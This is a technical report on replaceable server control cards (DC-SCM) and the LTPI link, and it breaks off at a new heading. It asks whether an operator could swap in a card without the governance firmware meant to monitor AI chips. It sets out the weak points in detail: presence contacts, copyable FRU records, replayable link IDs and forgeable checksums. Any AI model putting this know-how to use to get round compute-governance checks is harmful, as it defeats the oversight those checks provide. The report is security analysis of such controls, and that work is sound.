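# Replaceable server control cards (DC-SCM) and the risk of an uncontrolled substitute

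## Server management and the replaceable control card

The Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) is a standard for a small circuit board that plugs into a server and carries the parts that manage and secure it. The Open Compute Project, an industry body through which companies share data center hardware designs, publishes the standard. On older servers, these parts sit on the motherboard with the processors and memory. On a server that follows the standard, the processors and memory are on the Host Processor Module (HPM), or host board, and the management and security parts are on the DC-SCM, or control card. A technician can replace the control card without replacing the host board.

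Some researchers have proposed using the control card to monitor or limit AI chips on behalf of a government or another outside party. But the server's operator can replace the card. If a different card runs the server equally well and lacks the monitoring software, the arrangement depends on the operator's goodwill, unless another part of the server or an outside inspector reveals the change.

### The computer that manages the computer

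Almost every server contains a second, much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor and firmware (the stored software that starts and runs a device), and it works independently of the main processors. Administrators reach it over a network, so they can restart a server from another city even if its operating system has crashed. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) lists the BMC's usual functions: switching the server's power, discovering devices, reading sensors, updating firmware remotely, logging events and reporting errors.

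The same powers make the BMC an attractive target. An intruder who controls it can turn the machine off or tamper with its boot firmware, working beneath the operating system and mostly undetected by it. According to a 2019 account by Dropbox, Facebook engineers examined the closed-source BMC software of the time and found many bugs and unneeded features. They wrote a replacement, OpenBMC, which began at a company hackathon in 2014 and grew into a shared project with IBM, Intel, Google and Microsoft. OpenBMC now runs on many control cards. It is open source, so any operator can read it, alter it and build a private version.

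### Roots of trust, signatures, secure boot and attestation

An administrator who suspects that someone has tampered with a BMC cannot rely on the BMC's own reports, because tampered firmware can falsify them. A second chip could check the BMC, but it also runs firmware that someone could tamper with. Designers therefore choose one component, make it small and hard to alter, and assume that it behaves correctly. This component is the root of trust, and every other check on the server's firmware starts from it.

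Cloudflare uses a separate chip for this, the ASPEED AST1060, which authenticates firmware, installs updates and restores a good copy after corruption. Slides by Takken (2022) of IBM describe a fuller set of functions for a root of trust on a control card. The root of trust filters commands to the flash memory that stores firmware, blocking writes to forbidden addresses, and checks the BMC at power-on before letting it start.

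Three ideas recur in descriptions of such chips, and people often blur them.

A *digital signature* is a piece of data attached to a file. The firmware's maker computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, because changing a single bit changes the hash. The signature does nothing by itself, and although it identifies the signer, it does not show whether the firmware is good, recent, or running on any particular machine.

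With *secure boot*, a device checks the signature on a piece of firmware against a public key it already holds before running that firmware, and it refuses to start firmware that fails. The check happens locally, so no outside party learns the result, and the outcome depends entirely on whose public key the device holds.

In *attestation*, a chip with its own secret key signs a statement of the device's identity and the hashes of the firmware it has loaded. The statement usually includes a random number just supplied by the verifier, the party requesting it, so that an old answer can't be reused. The verifier compares the hashes with a list of acceptable ones and decides what to do. In a simple example from Microsoft, a root of trust can grant the BMC temporary access to a debugging interface only after the BMC has attested to its trustworthiness. Attestation doesn't block anything by itself,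 because some other component or person has to request it, check the answer against the expected values, and withhold something if the answer is wrong. Contributors from companies including Microsoft, Google and Intel helped write the Open Compute Project (2020) specification for attestation of system components.

The difference matters a great deal when the root of trust is on a removable card. An operator could write new BMC firmware, sign it with their own private key, and store the matching public key in the root of trust of a blank card. The signature would be valid and secure boot would succeed. Every check on the card would work as designed, even though the firmware was wrong. Only a party outside the card, with an independent record of the expected keys and firmware, would have grounds to reject it.

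### Why these parts left the motherboard

Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers and designed its card with Lenovo under the name Project Argus, cites mostly cost and convenience as reasons for putting the parts on a card. None of the points above was the reason for doing so.

The most concrete reason to move the BMC off the motherboard is the price of circuit board. Modern memory and expansion links run so fast that a motherboard needs expensive insulating material and many layers of wiring to carry their signals cleanly. BMCs have sped up much less. The expansion link on Cloudflare's new servers runs at 32 billion transfers per second, while the one on its chosen BMC chip, the ASPEED AST2600, runs at 5 billion. A BMC on the motherboard therefore takes up expensive board that it does not need. Cloudflare's new host board has 14 or more layers, but the control card needs only 8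 or 10 layers of cheaper material.

If the management and security requirements stay the same, Cloudflare can reuse a card design in the next generation of servers, which lowers the cost of the upgrade and may reduce waste. It can also improve security within a generation by modifying or replacing the card without changing the far more complicated host board. Because the connector is standard, Cloudflare can maintain one OpenBMC image for many servers. The image identifies the server from stored product information and loads the matching hardware description.

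Choice of supplier was a large part of the appeal for Dropbox, which imagined a buyer picking from two or three BMC cards in a marketplace and ordering a million of them. Dropbox also argued that the card would help security because it changes more slowly than the servers around it, which gives engineers time to harden one design properly. Previously, they had faced a different BMC arrangement on every platform.

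These are good reasons, but each creates a problem for anyone who wants the card to enforce a rule against its owner. If swapping the card can upgrade security without a new host board, it can also downgrade it. A healthy market in compatible cards also gives the owner possible substitutes.

### From RunBMC to DC-SCM 2.2

Dropbox contributed version 1.0 of RunBMC, an early standard for a removable BMC, to the Open Compute Project in 2019. RunBMC put the BMC on a module with a 260-pin connector of the kind used for laptop memory, and Dropbox estimated that the chosen signals would cover 95 to 99 percent of what server platforms required. Security chips were optional. The idea of DC-SCM is about as old as that of RunBMC, although DC-SCM is often taken for its successor. The Open Compute Project's *Server/Archive* lists a "First Look" at the Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module dated 15 March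 2019.

DC-SCM 1.0 used a different connector. OpenPOWER Foundation's *ac922interposer*, a design for attaching such a card to an existing IBM server, identifies it as the SFF-TA-1002 "4C+" type. This type has an extra 28-pin section taken from the Open Compute Project's standard for network cards. Two simple serial links carried many slow control signals between the boards, such as fault reports and reset requests.

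Those links were the weak point, and revision 2.0, of July 2022, replaced them with LTPI, a single fast serial link that carries many slow signals at once. Intel's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface (LTPI) IP User Guide* describes LTPI as offering higher bandwidth and better scalability. The revision also rearranged the connector, whose standard set of signals is called DC-SCI. A change log in a draft *DC-SCI Pin Definition*, covering June 2021 to March 2022, shows that this took a lot of bargaining. The drafters added a USB option at HPE's request in July 2021 and rearranged a group of pins for IBM two weeks later. Many pins ended up with two or more permitted uses.

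A card that fits the slot will not necessarily work in it. Cloudflare notes that revision 2.0 left several design choices to implementers, and it published its own, including the pin assignments and the locking mechanism, to make its cards more likely to work across vendors. The Open Compute Project, which developed the standard, was working on the same problem. Its *DC-MHS 03-15-23* (2023), a set of meeting slides, mentions a separate design specification, "HPM Common Circuits Type 1", intended to make host boards behave consistently whichever company's processor they carry.

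Revision 2.1 was a modest update. The same slides list two vertical card shapes, error corrections, and an alternative use for one debugging pin. For cards that serve two host systems at once, the revision added optional connections for an Ethernet signal and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and signed records of what a computer loaded at startup. The specification was available by June 2023, according to the Open Compute Project's *08/16/23 DC-MHS Public Meeting* (2023). A later copy of the *DC-SCI Pin Definition* follows a version of the 2.1 connector dated 8 April 2024, so corrections continued after release.

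The newest DC-SCM revision in use by mid-2026 is 2.2. Lattice makes programmable chips that run the link, and its *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface Reference Design* complies with DC-SCM 2.2 and LTPI 1.2. The clearest public record of what changed is in the December 2025 release notes in the Open Compute Project's *DC-SCM LTPI Reference Implementation* (2023), when the code moved to LTPI 1.2. They describe fuller rules for handling errors and new conditions for deciding that the link has failed. It is less clear whether 2.2 changed much beyond the link. Products lag behind 2.2. Antmicro's *Improvements to DC-SCM 2.1 reference platform* (2026) still presented a 2.1 card as the company's current open design in April 2026, and the two models that Flex (2025) sells follow 2.0 and 2.1.

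### How common the cards are

By 2026 the control card is an ordinary commercial part. HPE's *Security management of DC-SCM* covers several of its server product lines. Supermicro's *SYS-112C-TN* (2026), a datasheet for a general-purpose server, lists the management network port, rear USB ports and video output as coming "via DC-SCM". Lenovo's *System I/O board (DCSCM) replacement* gives a service procedure for removing and installing the card. Buyers can also choose makers other than Flex, since the Open Compute Project's marketplace has carried the *PEGATRON OCP DC-SCM 2.0* and the *Axiado 1U Smart SCM (DC-SCM 2.0)*. Axiado advertises its card as a common solution for different host boards.

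Nobody seems to publish a count of the servers that contain a DC-SCM. The examples above are mostly general-purpose machines, and Cloudflare's are edge servers, which sit close to internet users, so these examples are weak evidence about the large clusters that train AI models. Intel names NVIDIA, along with AMD, Dell, Google, Meta and Microsoft, among the companies backing the wider modular server effort that includes DC-SCM, but a company can back a standard without using it in every AI server.

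### When the operator is the adversary

Data center security normally treats the operator as a defender. In *New TCG Work Group formed to overcome malicious attacks against data centers* (2023), the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, promised operators tools for protecting their own facilities. It described an attacker who places a device called an interposer on the wiring between a processor and its root of trust, captures the signals that pass, and perhaps injects startup code. The usual model therefore allows for an attacker with physical access to the hardware, but it assumes that the operator would want to know about the attack.

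Governance firmware, which reports on or limits the use of AI chips for a party other than the operator, reverses that assumption. The operator may now want to remove the control, and it has advantages that few intruders have. It owns the building and can take as long as the work requires. It can buy cards openly, follow the manufacturer's service instructions, and start from open designs such as Antmicro's, which the company offers as a base for derivative products. Custom management firmware is not suspicious, since ServeTheHome reported at a 2022 industry summit that companies were already using the cards to load their own. A recently changed card is not suspicious either, because cards fail and technicians replace them.

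The operator's one firm constraint is that the server must keep doing useful work. A substitute card that leaves the AI chips unpowered or the processors unable to start gains the operator nothing. The question is therefore whether an operator could fit an "uncontrolled card", meaning a control card that runs the server normally but lacks the required governance firmware, and, if so, whether a check by the host board, the processors, the AI chips or an outside inspector would reveal it.

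A card can be uncontrolled without being a *counterfeit*, which is a card that misrepresents who made it. The operator might buy a genuine card from a reputable supplier, with a valid maker's certificate and a sound root of trust. That card would pass an authenticity test but would still be uncontrolled if nobody had installed the governance firmware. A counterfeit, meanwhile, could carry a faithful copy of the governance firmware and comply with every rule.

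A *faulty* card may also fail to report or to enforce a limit, but it does so by accident and often has other symptoms. An honest operator will want it repaired, but a dishonest one can falsely claim a fault, so missing reports from a card are ambiguous evidence for an inspector.

If an outsider infects the card, the operator is the victim and has every reason to run security checks and act on the results. The original hardware is probably still in place with altered firmware on it, which is what secure boot is designed to prevent. An operator who swaps the card does not have to get altered firmware past the original card's protections. If the root of trust is on the card, the chip that would have blocked the altered firmware is removed with it.

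## What moves onto the card and how the server starts

Project Argus, the card that Cloudflare designed with Lenovo, is a useful example because the two companies published most of the design. *Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) lists the parts, assigns the pins and sets out a 14-step startup sequence. The card follows revision 2.0 of the standard, and other manufacturers' cards may differ in some of these details.

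### The parts on each board

The card has four main chips. The BMC is an ASPEED AST2600, with 1 GB of working memory and 128 MB of flash for its firmware. The root of trust is an AST1060. A TPM sits on a small removable module. The fourth is a complex programmable logic device (CPLD), whose logic engineers can reprogram. It runs the card's end of the LTPI link and handles the power signals, the buttons and most of the lights.

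The card also holds the flash memory for the UEFI firmware, the startup code that the main processors run before any operating system. Engineers often still call this firmware the BIOS. The card's outer edge has the management network port, a video output, USB sockets and the server's power button.

The host board keeps the processors, the memory and the voltage regulators that feed them. Its own CPLD switches on the processors' power supplies in the right order. A small memory chip on the board holds the FRU (field replaceable unit) record, a description of the board that the card reads at startup. A field replaceable unit is a part that a technician can change on site. The host board supplies the card with 12 volts, and with a small current from a coin cell battery when the server is unplugged.

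The UEFI flash is on the card, so the main processors fetch their startup firmware across the connector. Without a card, the host board is unmanaged and its processors have no startup code to run. An operator who removes the original card must therefore fit a replacement that supplies working UEFI firmware as well as a BMC. Whoever supplies the card also supplies the TPM, which stores the record of what the server loaded, and chooses the UEFI firmware unless the processor itself checks it.

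Nguyen and colleagues point out that the root of trust, the AST1060, does not authenticate the contents of the card's CPLD. They rely instead on the CPLD, a Lattice MachXO3D, to protect itself with its own secure boot and a second stored copy of its configuration. The BMC can reprogram the CPLD through a debugging port. This is slightly awkward because the CPLD drives the signals that turn on the host board.

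Later products keep the same division of parts. Flex's card for revision 2.1 also carries a root-of-trust module and a TPM module. Flex advertises the card for any server with a matching connector pin-out, and offers to qualify other management software in place of the default OpenBMC.

### The signals that decide whether a server starts

The DC-SCI connector has 168 contacts. Most carry power, ground or routine data, but a few determine whether the server starts and whose firmware it runs. Several of these concern standby power, which keeps management circuits running while the main processors are off.

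| Signal | Source | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Presence (two contacts) | Host board, returned by the card | Shows that a card is fully seated |
| FRU power | Card | Powers the host board's FRU memory before the rest of the board |
| Standby enable | Card | Turns on the host board's standby power |
| Standby ready | Host board | Reports that the standby voltages are stable |
| Standby reset | Card | Holds the host board in reset until the card releases it |
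| QSPI bus | Host board | Reads the UEFI flash and, on some servers, the TPM on the card |
| SPI bus | Card | Communicates with devices on the host board, such as its CPLD |
| JTAG port | Card | Programs logic chips on the host board and gives access to processor debugging |

To detect a card, the host board connects one presence contact to ground and checks whether the card returns the same low voltage on the other. The *DC-SCI Pin Definition* requires the presence contacts to be shorter than the ground contacts, so they touch later and the presence signal appears only when the card is properly inserted. A wire joining the two presence contacts would produce the same voltage, so the signal does not identify the card.

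The card supplies up to 200 milliamps through the FRU power contact, enough to run the host board's FRU memory chip while the rest of the board is off. The card can then read the board's description before deciding whether to turn it on.

The standby enable contact moved more than once while the pin layout was being drafted. In July 2021 it was kept apart from a presence contact because a short circuit between two such important signals "would not be good". In August it was moved next to the reset contact and away from two network interfaces, to avoid electrical interference. These are sensible precautions against accidents, but the change log records no comparable discussion of a malicious card.

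JTAG is a standard port for testing and programming chips. On Argus, the BMC controls a JTAG port that reaches across the connector to the host board. Nguyen and colleagues write that the BMC can use it to program any programmable device on that board, including the CPLD, and to access the processors' debugging features. The card may therefore be able to rewrite the host board's CPLD, including any logic there that checks the card. The standard connector reserves five contacts for JTAG, so the port is not unique to Argus.

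Several slower buses give the BMC access to power supplies, drive connections and voltage regulators. The AST1060 sits on three of the buses that cross the connector and can filter the commands on them. This filtering protects the host board from a BMC that an intruder has taken over, provided the root of trust is still sound.

Nguyen and colleagues reserve another pair of contacts to attest the processor on Intel platforms, over a line that runs from the BMC or the root of trust to the processor. Their description suggests that the card would request the evidence and the processor would supply it.

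### From presence to host power

The startup sequence takes the server from no power at all to running processors.

**Power reaches the card in steps 1 to 3.** The server's power supply feeds 12 volts to an electronic fuse on the host board. If the presence signal shows that the card is fully seated, the fuse passes the power to the card. The card's regulators then start the root of trust, the BMC and the supply for the host board's FRU memory.

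Here the host board checks only that the card is present, and on Argus even this check is optional. Nguyen and colleagues strongly encourage host board designers to use a fuse controlled by the presence signal, but allow them to leave that control out because a screw and an internal lock already hold the card in place. The card is not designed to be inserted or removed while the server has power, so the server must be shut down to swap it.

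**The card checks its own firmware (steps 4 to 6).** At power-on, the AST1060 first verifies its own encrypted firmware before running it. It uses a public key that the manufacturer has written into write-once memory on the chip.

The AST1060 then checks the signature on the BMC's firmware. If the main copy fails, the AST1060 tries a fallback copy, and if that fails too, the BMC does not start. It checks the UEFI firmware the same way, with a main copy and a fallback. The AST1060 repeats the BMC check whenever the BMC resets and the UEFI check whenever the host resets.

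All these checks use keys stored on the card, so a replacement card with the operator's own keys would also pass them.

**Step 7. The card examines the host board.** The BMC starts far enough to read the host board's FRU record, and this read is mandatory. The BMC may also authenticate the host board cryptographically, but Nguyen and colleagues mark this as optional and specify no method.

If the BMC does not recognize the FRU record, it falls back to a minimal configuration and the startup sequence halts. In this configuration, the BMC should still offer remote screen access, firmware updates, and remote commands to turn the host on or off or reset it, with the fans running at 80 percent. Presumably the automatic sequence stops and an administrator can then intervene, although Nguyen and colleagues do not explain how the power-on command fits with the halt.

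**In steps 8 to 10, the host board gets standby power.** If the compatibility check succeeds, the card asserts standby enable. The host board turns on its standby circuits and asserts standby ready when their voltages are within range. The host board performs this check on itself, and the signal indicates only that its voltages are good. The card's CPLD then releases the reset line.

The sequence is inconsistent about when the reset line is released. The AST1060 root of trust releases it at step 6, and the CPLD releases it again at step 10 under a slightly different name. One plausible reading is that the AST1060 lifts its own hold at step 6 and the CPLD passes the release on at step 10, when the host board has enough power to respond. The order matters because the BMC has not yet read anything from the host board at step 6.

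**In steps 11 to 14, the processors start.** Once the reset line is free, other interfaces between the boards may begin operating. The host board's CPLD brings the processors and their supporting chips to a soft-off state, in which they have standby power but are not running. A request to start the host may come from various sources, but the server typically blocks it until the BMC grants permission. The host board's CPLD then turns on the main supplies in order.

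Nguyen and colleagues say the wait at step 13 leaves time for the BMC's startup, security services and "attestations" before the reset line is released. The word "attestations" is the only hint of a further check. They do not name the component that attests or the party that receives the evidence, and they leave error handling during the power sequence out of scope. The word alone is weak evidence of a further check, particularly because the timing depends on which of the two reset releases they mean.

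The card still controls the host board's power after startup. Argus supports a "virtual reseat", in which the card withdraws the standby enable signal and the host board's power rails shut off or drain to below 5 percent of their normal voltage. Power returns when the card asserts the signal again. The effect is much like unplugging the host board and plugging it back in, without anyone touching the server.

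### The checks run mostly one way

Before the processors start, the card authenticates its own firmware, the BMC's firmware and the UEFI firmware, and reads the host board's description. It may also require cryptographic proof of the host board's identity. The host board confirms, at most, that something is fully seated in the slot. The card does not present a certificate to the host board, sign a random number for it, or send it a list of firmware hashes at any step.

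Having the card check the host board before powering it makes sense for the buyer the designers had in mind. Cloudflare hardens and reuses the card, which must work with many host boards. Some of those boards may need different settings, so the check helps to avoid a bad match. An honest operator gains less from having the host board check the card, because they chose the card themselves.

The startup order also limits the host board's ability to check the card. The board's power rails stay off until the card turns them on at step 8, so the board's own CPLD probably could not begin a check before then. That CPLD performs the final power-up at step 14, which would be a natural place for a check because the board could still withhold power at that step.

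However, Nguyen and colleagues' specification covers the card and explicitly excludes the design of the host board. A host board manufacturer could add a test of the card without contradicting the specification, so the absence of such a test from it is weak evidence about what every host board does. Manufacturers can also connect the two boards more closely, as HPE does with a binding process that creates a trust relationship between the card and the host board.

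The sequence does show that an Argus card can start a host board that performs no such test. Nguyen and colleagues also state that the card's power states follow the revision 2.0 base specification, so other cards probably use the same basic order. But one card's compliance does not show everything the standard requires of a host board, and it shows even less about what revisions 2.1 and 2.2 require.

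### What the FRU record contains

The only mandatory examination of the host board is reading its FRU record. Argus requires a specific block of data within that record. The fields are listed below, with offsets and lengths in bytes.

| Offset | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Record type |
| 1 | 1 | End-of-list marker and format version |
| 2 | 1 | Record length |
| 3 | 1 | Checksum of the record |
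| 4 | 1 | Checksum of the header |
| 5 | 3 | Manufacturer ID, set to the Open Compute Project's number |
| 8 | 1 | Version of this record format |
| 9 | 2 | DC-SCM revision, here 2.0 |
| 11 | 1 | DC-SCM version, here 1.0 |
| 12 | 2 | LTPI revision, here 1.0 |
| 14 | 1 | LTPI version, here 1.0 |
| 15 | 1 | DC-SCM type, with no types yet defined |
| 16 | 16 | Reserved |
| 31 | 32 | Manufacturer's own data, such as board ID and type |

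(The last offset should probably be 32, since the reserved field before it already occupies byte 31.)

Nearly all of this concerns compatibility. The fields give the versions of the standard and the link that the board supports, so that the card can take suitable action. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of updating the BMC's firmware or the programmable logic on the host board. The manufacturer ID contains the Open Compute Project's number, so it would be the same on boards from different companies. Only the last 32 bytes can hold details of a particular board. The BMC can also identify the model from a product name elsewhere in the FRU data.

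The record has no field for a key, a certificate or a signature. Its two checksums are simple sums that catch accidental corruption, and anyone who edits the record can recalculate them. A signature of the kind that the AST1060 verifies would not fit, because it takes 96 bytes and the entire block is about 64 bytes long.

A board that presents the right bytes therefore passes the mandatory part of step 7. This is useful for ordinary development work. Antmicro publishes an open design for a breakout board that lets engineers test a card without a server, and suggests that a custom version could mimic the relevant functions of a particular host board. Distinguishing a good imitation from the real host board would require the optional cryptographic authentication.

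DMTF's *PMCI FRU Format and Access Proposal WIP v2*, a draft from a standards body for computer management, includes a file containing a signature over the entire FRU record. The signature would reveal an edited record but not a copied one, because someone could copy all the bytes, including the signature, to another board's memory chip. To show that a board is the original, a chip on it must hold a secret key and use it to answer a fresh challenge.

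Newer FRU records describe the host board in much more detail. In the version that Antmicro described in April 2026, the host board stores a structured file describing its interfaces and internal connections. The programmable chip on the card reads this file and reconfigures itself to match the host board's control signals before the host starts. The card still examines the host board, and fitting a different card is now easier because the host board supplies much of the information a card needs to run it.

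### Axiado's alternative

Some of these features depend on Cloudflare's choice of chips, and a second published design uses different ones. *Project Tahoe DC-SCM 2.0* (Kondapalli, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) describes a card from Axiado that combines the BMC, root of trust and TPM in a single chip, the AX3000. The chip also has a hardware firewall and four small neural network processors for spotting unusual traffic. It can't run LTPI by itself, so the card has a separate programmable chip, an AMD Spartan 7 FPGA, for the link.

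Tahoe's root of trust works along the same lines as the one on Argus. It authenticates and measures its own firmware, then the BMC and UEFI firmware, and then releases the host from reset. But the version of the card that Kondapalli and colleagues describe has no secure boot for the FPGA, whereas the equivalent chip on Argus at least checks itself. On the other hand, the pin assignments connect the standby enable, ready and reset signals directly to the AX3000, so less depends on that unprotected FPGA. (The startup table still assigns the step 10 reset release to the FPGA, which is hard to square with the pin assignments.)

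The AX3000 also contains a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. This secret seeds the chip's secret keys and should make it hard to copy one Tahoe card's identity to another. But a card's identity protects against substitution only if another party requests it, and Tahoe's startup sequence has no step in which the host board makes that request.

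Tahoe's startup sequence is almost word for word the same as Argus's. The card authenticates its own firmware and must read the host board's FRU record, but authenticating the host board is optional. The required FRU block is also the same, including the misplaced final offset. Axiado evidently reused at least part of the Argus text, because Tahoe's startup table refers to sections 16.2.2 to 16.2.4 for details of secure boot. Those sections are missing from Tahoe's specification but exist in the Argus one, published five months earlier. The agreement therefore shows that a second company found the sequence acceptable, but it adds little evidence that the standard itself works this way.

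The TPM's location is a more practical difference. On Argus, the TPM module comes off the card once someone removes a tamper-proof screw, so an operator who swaps the card might be able to move the original TPM to the new one. An inspector who recognizes the server only by its TPM's identity key would then see the expected key on an uncontrolled card. On Tahoe, the TPM is inside the AX3000 with the BMC and the root of trust, so replacing the card also removes the original TPM. An inspector who had recorded its key could notice the change.

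## The LTPI link and what it can prove

LTPI, the serial link between the two boards, could carry a challenge from the host board to the card's root of trust, but its designers built it to save wires. The exchange at link startup establishes that the two boards can work together. It does not identify who made either board or which firmware each one runs.

### Eight wires in place of many

A GPIO (general-purpose input/output) signal uses a single wire between two chips, which is either high or low. The two serial links of DC-SCM 1.0 carried only GPIO signals, sending the states of many of them one after another. LTPI can also carry I2C, a slow two-wire bus commonly used for sensors and small memory chips, and UART, a slow serial port that engineers commonly use for text consoles.

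Intel lists four signals on the link: a transmit clock, transmit data, a receive clock and receive data. Each travels on a differential pair, two wires that carry opposite voltages. The receiver reads the difference between them, so electrical noise that affects both wires equally cancels out. The link therefore uses eight wires, and it can carry data in both directions at once.

A programmable chip, a CPLD or an FPGA, runs the link at each end, and chip makers supply ready-made logic for it. Lattice Semiconductor's *DC-SCM LTPI IP Core* (2022), a user guide to one such product, gives the most detailed public account of how the link behaves. It covers LTPI 1.0, and later revisions have changed some details.

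Everything on the link travels in 16-byte frames. The first byte is a special symbol that marks the start, the second gives the frame type, the next 13 hold data, and the last is a checksum. The sender encodes each byte as 10 bits to keep the numbers of ones and zeros on the wire roughly equal, so a frame takes 160 bits.

### How the link starts

**Link detect.** Both boards begin at 25 MHz with one bit per clock cycle, a speed every LTPI device must support. Each sends link-detect frames continuously. The receiver shifts its reading of the incoming bits one position at a time until it finds the start symbol and then three frames with correct checksums. Each side then sends at least 255 frames and receives at least seven in a row. If one side finishes early and moves on, the other follows at once.

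**Speed selection.** The card and the host board list the speeds they support in their link-detect frames, and both pick the fastest one in common. In Lattice Semiconductor's example, the card supports 200, 100 and 25 MHz and the host board supports 100 and 25 MHz, so they settle on 100 MHz. Both can also use double data rate, which sends two bits per clock cycle. The host board moves on after receiving three frames that name the same speed. Before LTPI 1.2, the card only had to send seven such frames, but it must now also receive at least one, according to the Open Compute Project's release notes.

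In the **Advertise** stage, the boards switch to the chosen speed, find the start of a frame again, and send lists of their features for at least a millisecond.

**Configure and accept.** The card sends a configure frame with the features it wants. The host board replies with an accept frame, which enables only the features that the card requested and the board supports. For UART speed, the board accepts any rate up to its own maximum. If no matching reply arrives within 32 frames, the card goes back to advertising.

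In the **Operation** stage, the link carries ordinary signals. If it loses three frames in a row, it starts again from the beginning, although the guide's state diagram seems to allow seven.

The minimum frame counts and the one-millisecond wait together take a little under 3 milliseconds, excluding frame alignment and clock changes. The main frames carry the following information.

| Frame | Sender | Main fields |
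|---|---|---|
| Link detect | Both | LTPI version, supported speeds |
| Link speed | Both | LTPI version, chosen speed |
| Advertise | Both | 16-bit ID, supported channels, number of GPIOs, I2C and UART settings |
| Configure | Card | Requested features |
| Accept | Host board | Accepted features |
| Operational I/O | Both | Current GPIO, UART, I2C and manufacturer-defined signals |
| Operational data | Both | Read or write command, address, up to 4 bytes of data |

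By the end, each board has received the other's maximum speed and supported channels. The only field that resembles a name is the 16-bit ID, which Intel describes as manufacturer-defined. None of these frames contains a certificate, a signature or a firmware hash. No field refers to an earlier session, so the link starts the same way after a card swap as after a power cut.

### Carrying many signals on one link

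LTPI uses time-division multiplexing, in which each signal gets a fixed place in a repeating frame. The sending chip samples its input wires and fills in the frame, and the receiving chip sets its output wires to match.

GPIOs are either low-latency or normal-latency. Each low-latency GPIO has its own bit in every frame. Normal-latency GPIOs share a smaller group of bits in rotation, and a counter in the frame shows which GPIOs the bits currently represent. If there are *N* normal-latency signals and *b* bits for them in each frame, a full update takes *N*/*b* frames, rounded up.

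Intel's example design runs at 100 MHz with double data rate, or 200 million bits per second, and has 16 GPIOs of each class. The time per frame is

160 bits ÷ 200,000,000 bits per second = 0.8 microseconds.

A low-latency GPIO therefore updates 1.25 million times a second. The 16 normal-latency GPIOs update just as often, because each I/O frame has a bit for each of them. In an example from Lattice Semiconductor, 64 normal-latency inputs share 8 bits, so a full update takes eight frames, or 6.4 microseconds at the same speed. That is quick enough for a fault light or a presence signal.

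UART signals change faster, so the link samples each one three times per frame. With 0.8-microsecond frames, it takes about 33 samples of each bit from a serial port running at 115,200 bits per second.

I2C is harder to tunnel, and simple sampling would not work, because the chips at both ends drive the same wires and each must wait for the other. The LTPI logic instead recognizes events on the bus, such as a start, a stop, a 0 or a 1, and sends a 4-bit code for each. The near side holds the clock wire low while the far side recreates the event and sends back a confirmation. The I2C standard allows this kind of pause, so the link behaves like a slow but otherwise normal bus for the chips at either end.

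When the raw data channel is needed, a data frame replaces an I/O frame and carries a command to read or write up to four bytes at a given address. The data frame still carries the low-latency GPIOs, so urgent signals do not have to wait. In Lattice Semiconductor's version, the BMC always starts the exchange and the host board's logic responds. A simple read or write takes about 10 to 15 frames, or 8 to 12 microseconds at 200 million bits per second. The BMC can also use this channel to reach the registers of the host board's LTPI logic, if the board's designer has connected them.

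### Compatibility is not identity

Knowing that the card is "detected" or that the link is "up" does not establish that the right card is in place. Four properties are involved, and only one of them concerns which card it is.

*Electrical presence* means that something in the slot completes a circuit. As described earlier, a piece of wire could do this.

*Protocol compatibility* means that the two boards can complete link setup and exchange signals. A substitute card needs working LTPI logic to do this. That logic is easy to get because the Open Compute Project publishes source code for both ends of the link under a license that lets anyone use and alter it. In Intel's version, the designer sets whether the logic acts as the card or the host board.

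The 16-bit ID does little to prove that a card is the original. In Lattice Semiconductor's core, the designer enters the ID, which defaults to zero, and link setup doesn't depend on it. A manufacturer could add logic that rejects unfamiliar IDs, or use the 64 bits available for its own feature list as a sort of password. Either would stop a careless swap. But the link sends these values unencrypted and they are the same at every startup, so an operator with a logic analyzer could record them from the original card and program them into another one.

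Completing setup does not guarantee full compatibility. The I2C channel in the 2022 core needs an internal clock of at least 40 MHz, and that clock runs at a tenth of the link's data rate. At the 200 million bits per second in Intel's example, it would run at only 20 MHz. The link could come up normally and the I2C buses would still fail. An operator building a substitute card would have to deal with problems like this, but they are ordinary engineering problems that testing would find.

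*Error detection* is the job of the checksum at the end of each frame, a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the frame's contents as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed pattern using arithmetic without carries, and sends the 8-bit remainder. The receiver repeats the division and discards the frame if the remainders differ. LTPI's default pattern corresponds to the polynomial

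*x*⁸ + *x*² + *x* + 1.

The checksum catches every single-bit error, and a frame of random noise has only a 1 in 256 chance of passing. But the calculation uses no secret, so any card can produce a correct checksum for any frame it sends.

Someone who tampers with the link doesn't need to recalculate the whole checksum. Flipping the lowest bit of the last byte before the checksum flips the lowest three bits of the checksum, whatever the rest of the frame contains. A device spliced into the wiring could make both changes, and the receiver would accept the altered frame.

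Lattice Semiconductor's core lets a designer change the polynomial and the starting value, but this doesn't make the link private. There are at most 65,536 combinations, and a laptop could try them all against a few recorded frames almost instantly.

*Authenticated identity* requires the card to sign a fresh challenge with a key that the operator can't extract. LTPI's frames have no place for the challenge or the signature. A 96-byte signature, the size used on Cloudflare's card, would not fit in a frame's 13 bytes of data.

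### Revisions 1.1 and 1.2

Neither LTPI 1.1 nor LTPI 1.2 seems to have added authentication or encryption. According to the Open Compute Project's release notes, LTPI 1.1 added one requirement, that the link send certain I2C confirmations at least three times so that they are not lost if one frame is corrupted. LTPI 1.2 changed error handling, timeouts and speed selection. These changes also concern reliability, and none involves a cryptographic key.

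Other accounts agree. The Open Compute Project's *DC-SCM 2.1 LTPI Specification*, a talk by engineers from Intel, Lattice and AMD about LTPI 1.1, dealt with reliability and the practical difficulty of building and testing the link. Lattice's reference design for LTPI 1.2, updated in June 2026, lists no security for the link among its features. Release notes and feature lists are indirect evidence about a specification, but authentication would have required stored keys and probably new frames and setup steps, and a chip maker would have good reason to advertise it.

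The word "secure" in the card's name can mislead here, as can some of the documentation. Intel writes that the card ensures signals "are transmitted securely and efficiently" over the link. Intel's frame layouts have a checksum but no field to prove who sent the frame, so "securely" probably means little more than "reliably".

### Running authentication over the link

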